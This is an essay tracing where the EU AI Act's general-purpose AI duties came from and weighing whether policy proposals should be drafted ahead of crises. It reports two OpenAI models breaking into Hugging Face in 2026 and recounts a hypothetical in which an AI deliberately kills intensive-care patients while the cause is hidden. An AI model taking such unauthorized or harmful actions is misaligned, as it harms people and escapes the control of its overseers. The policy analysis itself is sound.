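Many of the final Act's requirements for developers existed in some form before ChatGPT, but the methods for deciding which models needed stricter rules, and the ways companies could show compliance, date from 2023.

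| Element of the final Act | Where it came from | Older than ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose AI | Future of Life Institute proposals; French text, May 2022 | Yes |
| Technical documentation | High-risk rules of 2021, extended in the French text | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Council text, November 2022 | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | High-risk rules of 2021, extended in the French text | Yes |
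| Risk assessment and mitigation | Future of Life Institute and French text, 2022; limited to systemic risks in the trilogue | Yes, in broader form |
| Model evaluation | Outside assessment proposed by the Future of Life Institute in 2022; rapporteurs' audits, March 2023 | Partly |
| Reporting of serious incidents | High-risk rules of 2021, extended to models in November 2023 | Partly |
| Training-data summary | Rapporteurs' proposal, 17 April 2023 | No |
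| Copyright policy | Spanish compromise, November 2023 | No |
| Systemic-risk tier | Trilogue, 2023 | No |
| Compute threshold | Research proposals and trilogue, 2023 | No |
| Codes of practice for these models | Spanish compromise, November 2023 | No |

The drafters of 2023 borrowed heavily from other EU laws. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the two tiers follow the Digital Services Act, which puts general duties on all online platforms and heavier duties on very large ones. A developer's right to argue that its model poses no systemic risk resembles a procedure in the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant technology companies.

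The compute threshold was a late addition. The same analysis credits the Center for AI Governance with suggesting it, and cites a July 2023 paper that gave 10^26 operations as an example of a "simple approach" to identifying potentially dangerous models. Negotiators considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26. The threshold is easy to apply but likely to become outdated, because developers keep getting more capability from less computation. The Act therefore allows the Commission to change it.

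### One language model under four texts

Suppose a company trains a large language model with 3 × 10^25 operations and rents out access to it. A small recruitment firm uses the model to build a tool for ranking CVs, and the tool ranks women lower for engineering jobs because of a bias in the model.

Under the Commission's 2021 draft, this was the recruitment firm's problem, since the model's developer owed no high-risk duties.

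The Council's text would have made the developer share the duties, but only once the Commission had specified how. Until then, the developer would have had to give the firm information. If the developer had excluded hiring and every other high-risk use in good faith, with no reason to expect misuse, it would have been exempt from all these duties.

Article 28b would have required the developer to examine its data for bias before release, regardless of its terms of use. The recruitment firm would still have been responsible for its own tool, but it would have received documentation. Parliament's new Article 28a would also have protected it from unfair contract terms imposed by a larger supplier.

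Under the final Act, the developer has to document the model, tell the recruitment firm what the model can and cannot do, have a copyright policy and summarise the training content. Because training the model took more than 10^25 operations, the developer also has to evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Under Spain's threshold of 10^26, the developer would have avoided these extra duties unless the model had enough business users or the authorities had singled it out.

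It is less clear whether the developer would have to correct the bias. A systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* asks whether this leaves out problems that smaller models share. Bias in hiring is one such problem. For the recruitment firm, the main improvement on the 2021 draft is the right to know more about the model it is renting.

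### The rules in force

The Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, and the duties began to apply on 2 August. Uuk reports that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed the code, Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Omnibus, part of the Commission's Digital Omnibus package for simplifying digital law, did not delay these powers. It postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according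 to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The language model's developer therefore faces enforceable duties more than a year before the recruitment firm does. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules on models, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Benifei wants the office to go further, and Gao's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) quotes his complaint that the EU learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

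## Does the case show that governance professionals should prepare proposals in advance?

### The argument for preparing early

The strongest argument for preparing proposals in advance is that there is little time to write them after a shock. Politicians want to act within weeks, which is too little time for officials to study a subject from scratch, so officials turn to drafts, experts and legal tools they already know. People who start work on a proposal after the shock will probably finish after the decision.

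In the preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman argued for preparing proposals in advance. He wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that when one occurs, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought people like himself should keep alternatives alive until a crisis came.

In 2025, *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* applied this to AI. According to the post, congressional staff are easy to meet and often agree in principle, but they are waiting for an opportunity to act. Advocates who ask for a radical policy too soon seem not to understand how Washington works, and staff stop taking them seriously. The post therefore recommends publishing predictions and letting weak opportunities pass. When a good enough crisis comes, advocates can say "Called it" and present their proposals.

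The arguments became more practical in 2026. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the Substack writer gabsherm argues that good proposals on AI already exist but that their backers are badly placed to get them heard. gabsherm recommends winning the trust of legislative staff over several years, and circulating short proposals and clear definitions of the problem before industry supplies its own. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) for the think tank Chatham House, urges governments to draft "off-the-shelf" treaties that they could use soon after an AI crisis.

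Some people in AI policy also want every organisation to keep a runbook, a list of specific tasks for the first days of the crises it considers most likely, and to revise it twice a year. They compare the moment they have in mind to February 2020, just before COVID-19 took over politics. Similar reasoning applies to careers, where most of a person's influence may come from a few brief opportunities. Someone who believes this should work close to where those opportunities arise and be ready to drop other tasks.

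### What people prepare, and in which jobs

Draft proposals are only part of what these writers recommend.

| Preparation | In practice | Jobs that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft legal text | An article that fits the bill's structure and definitions | Parliamentary assistant, civil servant, think-tank researcher |
| Short problem definition | One page on what could go wrong and who should prevent it | Think-tank researcher, advocate |
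| Relationships with staff | Officials who answer the phone because earlier advice was good | Advocate, parliamentary assistant |
| Knowledge of procedure | Knowing who can still change a text, and until when | Civil servant, parliamentary assistant |
| Technical tests | A threshold or evaluation that a regulator could apply | Technical adviser |
| Plan for the first days | A list of who contacts whom, with which document | Advocate |

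Parliamentary assistants work most closely with the text of a bill. In Washington, committee staff do more of the drafting than the staff of individual members, according to *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. An assistant who knows a bill well can see where a new article would go and which other articles it would disrupt.

Civil servants draft the options ministers choose from and later carry out the decision. 80,000 Hours thinks implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas. But it generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because reaching a senior post takes so long. In the EU, national officials also negotiate the Council's text. An anonymous guide, *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb ’24)* (2024), recommends a career in a national administration partly because France and other governments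 resisted the rules on general-purpose AI so late in the process. Its top recommendation is the AI Office, which was then planning to hire 100 people.

Think-tank researchers have time to work out a rule before anyone asks for it. Technical advisers can tell them whether a regulator could measure what the rule requires. Some advisers later help write the standards that turn a law's general duties into specifications. Advocates bring this work to people who can use it, as the Future of Life Institute did with its 2022 workshop for parliamentary assistants.

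### The 2008 bank rescue

The usual supporting cases come from the United States. The best known is the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the $700 billion bank rescue of 2008. According to gabsherm, its terms followed a three-page proposal the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis hit.

Swagel (2009), an economist then at the Treasury, gives a different account. After the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, Swagel and a colleague, Neel Kashkari, wrote a memo with four options. The government could buy the banks' bad assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a public guarantee. The memo went through more than a dozen versions in March and April. Brookings (2018) traces it to a request Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson made in February.

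This was a list of options, and the Treasury saw no chance that Congress would approve any of them. The three-page bill was a separate document. It reached Congress on 20 September, five days after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and a timeline in Swagel's paper shows that it was drafted after the bankruptcy. Congress kept the core of the bill, broad authority to buy $700 billion of assets, but removed a clause that barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions and added several layers of oversight. The House rejected the rescue once before an amended version became law on 3 October.

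The Treasury then changed its plan. It had asked for the money to buy bad assets and had nearly finished preparing auctions for them by late October, but it never held the auctions. Instead, it bought stakes in the banks. Its staff took the terms from an early stage to completion in four days. Swagel believes that Paulson would have won no Republican votes in the House if he had asked to buy bank stakes at the start.

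Preparation clearly helped, because officials who had spent the spring comparing four options could switch from one to another in October. But the benefit came mostly from what they had learned, and they already worked in the department that had to act. The auctions had been prepared in far more detail but went unused.

### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to find a strategy for defending the United States against cyberattacks. In March 2020 the commission published 82 recommendations. Nine months later, the public learned that hackers had broken into government networks through SolarWinds software. gabsherm credits the commission with much of the content of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, and says that roughly 80 percent of its recommendations were implemented within five years.

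That figure is too generous. Ma and Montgomery (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, count 35 percent of the recommendations as fully implemented and another 34 percent as nearly so. The year before, the shares were 48 and 32 percent, or 80 percent in total. Some recommendations lost their fully implemented status between the two counts. During that year, the government cut staff and closed or weakened some of the bodies the commission had wanted to strengthen.

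Even 35 percent is a good result for a list of 82 proposals, but the commission had unusual advantages. Its chairman was a sitting senator, Angus King, and it could put its ideas into the defence authorisation act, which Congress passes every year. One of these acts created the office of a national cyber director, which was among the commission's main proposals. Both chambers passed that act days before the SolarWinds breach became public, so this success did not depend on the crisis.

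An international proposal prepared in advance also succeeded without a disaster. Chatham House describes a US-led draft amendment to phase down gases called hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The draft was complete years before enough governments were ready to adopt it, which they did at Kigali in 2016.

As gabsherm acknowledges, the legislation in the American cases came from relationships inside government. The cases are therefore better evidence for taking a job in a ministry or on a committee's staff than for writing proposals at an advocacy group.

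### Why the failures matter

People usually choose cases like this one because a law passed, which can make preparation look more effective than it is. Suppose 200 groups have a proposal ready when a crisis comes, and governments adopt 10 of them. Another 20 groups start from nothing, and governments adopt one of their proposals. Ten of the 11 adopted proposals were prepared in advance, but the success rate is 5 percent in both groups, so preparation made no difference. Someone would have to count the 190 prepared proposals that failed to discover this, and few people write about those.

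The Solarium reports are useful because they track a whole list of proposals, including the ones that failed. Ma and Montgomery have a category for recommendations that are stuck but "ready to be taken up if future crises spur action", which held two of the original 82 in 2025. The commission also wanted each chamber of Congress to have a single committee for cybersecurity. Five years later, despite a very large breach in that time, Congress still had "no appetite" for that. The reports cannot show what would have happened to the same ideas without preparation, but they do show that proposals published by one commission on the same day can have very different outcomes.

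It would also help to know how often crises lead to laws, but none of the works that recommend preparing for a crisis gives a figure. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that many crises change nothing. They chose their three case studies (the financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19) for variety, so the cases can't be used to estimate a rate. In their account, the outcome depends on whether people see the event as a shared crisis, whether someone has accepted authority to act, whether institutions exist to carry out decisions, and whether the main players' interests align. A draft treaty can speed up the creation of those institutions but does little for the other three conditions.

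### What the AI Act adds

Prepared and unprepared ideas competed in the same negotiations over the AI Act, which allows a comparison that the American cases mostly do not. Some ideas that had circulated since 2022 became law, such as documentation for companies building on a model, but so did several that entered the text only in 2023, such as the compute threshold. The Future of Life Institute had an article on outside assessment ready in 2022, but the final Act contains nothing so broad.

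So having a proposal ready in advance was neither necessary nor sufficient for it to succeed. But drafters of the late ideas borrowed from existing EU laws and from researchers who already worked on the subject. As at the Treasury in 2008, expertise built up earlier mattered more than finished text.

The strongest objection to generalising from the case is that the EU already had a bill open. Without such a bill, there is nothing to add a well-drafted article to. The Solarium Commission solved this problem by using the annual defence act. Wilkinson and colleagues find that crises speed up existing procedures but rarely create new ones. Someone choosing what to draft should therefore begin with the bills, reviews and budgets due in the next few years, since any of them might carry a new rule.

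The case also fits badly with Friedman's advice as the 2025 post applies it. The Future of Life Institute lobbied openly from August 2021, while the Council was still writing its text, rather than holding its proposals until ChatGPT came out. If it had held back to avoid seeming unserious, it would have missed that stage. The risk of seeming unserious is probably greater in Washington when no relevant bill is moving, though one reader of the post replied that policymakers are usually receptive if advocates admit they are trying to shift opinion slowly.

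Companies also prepare proposals, usually with more money. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing in the policy process?*, treat ChatGPT as a focusing event that concentrated more power in the largest technology firms. They argue that these firms now influence all of Kingdon's streams. Meta's 134 pages of suggested wording for the AI Act were the kind of ready-made text that governance professionals are advised to prepare, and gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists in the United States. Governance professionals still have reason to prepare, because an advocate with no text will be arguing over someone else's, but they also have reason to expect less from it, since officials in a crisis will have many proposals to choose from.

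### Whether to push before the evidence arrives

Some critics accept that preparation matters but think advocates used the window after ChatGPT badly. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that the window was too small for what advocates wanted. They asked for rules against dangers that had not yet appeared, so the burdens came first and the benefits were hard to see. Their warnings about AI-designed pathogens damaged their credibility when later evidence suggested that the current risk was limited. California's failed safety bill, SB 1047, left behind an organised opposition. In Europe, people who mainly wanted rules for general-purpose AI ended up defending the whole AI Act, including parts that industry and many right-wing politicians disliked.

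Leicht would have used the window to build institutions like the AI safety institutes, which gain expertise and provoke less resistance. Events since 2024 have weakened this argument. gabsherm notes that the US institute has since been restructured with a narrower mission, so institutions are vulnerable too. The EU's rules for models have held up better. When two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the Commission was weeks away from gaining the power to enforce them. If Parliament had waited for an incident like that before writing the rules, the Commission would probably have had no such power for years. Leicht's point about political resistance still stands, as the French government's opposition in late 2023 showed.

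Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, objects to waiting for a different reason. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI system that deliberately kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the cause, most people have lost interest. Elmore argues that an event changes minds only if people already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next, so advocates have to persuade the public first. One reader replied that advocates should also keep proposals and some credibility in reserve for the right moment, and Elmore saw no conflict between the two.

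The Hugging Face break-in was a partial test of preparing in advance. Readers of *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post from earlier in 2026 about ambiguous incidents, later remarked that the break-in was the kind of event the post had described. According to second-hand reports, some groups with runbooks found them helpful in responding.

A related objection is that political will is scarcer than proposals. For example, specialists have long recommended that companies selling synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, but the United States still does not require screening. The AI Act supports this objection up to a point. Proposals on general-purpose AI had been public for more than a year before the pressure that followed ChatGPT gave Tudorache a reason to use them.

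But advocates can work to build political will while they wait. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, recommends drafting blueprints for when interest rises, while also arguing that the subject matters and looking for measures that genuinely serve other goals. Tegmark took the last approach in 2022 when he made an argument to Parliament about the liability of European companies.

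### The risks for a career

Prepared solutions can go out of date. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the opioid laws that Congress passed in 2016 and 2018, which dealt mainly with prescriptions even though illegally made fentanyl had become the larger danger. Deaths kept rising until 2022. AI changes faster than drug markets, so a definition written for GPT-3 in 2022 or a compute threshold chosen in 2023 needs regular revision. A person whose reputation rests on one such proposal may struggle to abandon it.

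The policy window may also never open, or may open in another field. A researcher could spend five years on rules for AI in hospitals and then see the decisive event happen in banking. In the United States, a change of government can also shut people out, because many policy jobs are partisan. 80,000 Hours adds that long hours and low job security make burnout common, and that a harmful law is harder to reverse than a mistaken think-tank report.

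The career guide *The US AI policy landscape* warns beginners against specialising in AI too early. An intern in Congress spends much of the time answering phones, but learns how offices work and meets people who may later run them. That knowledge and those contacts stay useful whichever crisis comes, while a draft legal provision on foundation models is useful only if somebody wants to regulate them.

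The guide makes an exception for people who expect the most important decisions within three to five years. They have less time to build general experience, so the guide suggests working on AI sooner, for instance in congressional staff jobs, which often require only a bachelor's degree. A long doctorate is a poor choice for them. Newcomers can still catch up in narrow subjects, because many AI policy questions are so new that nobody has studied them for more than a few years.
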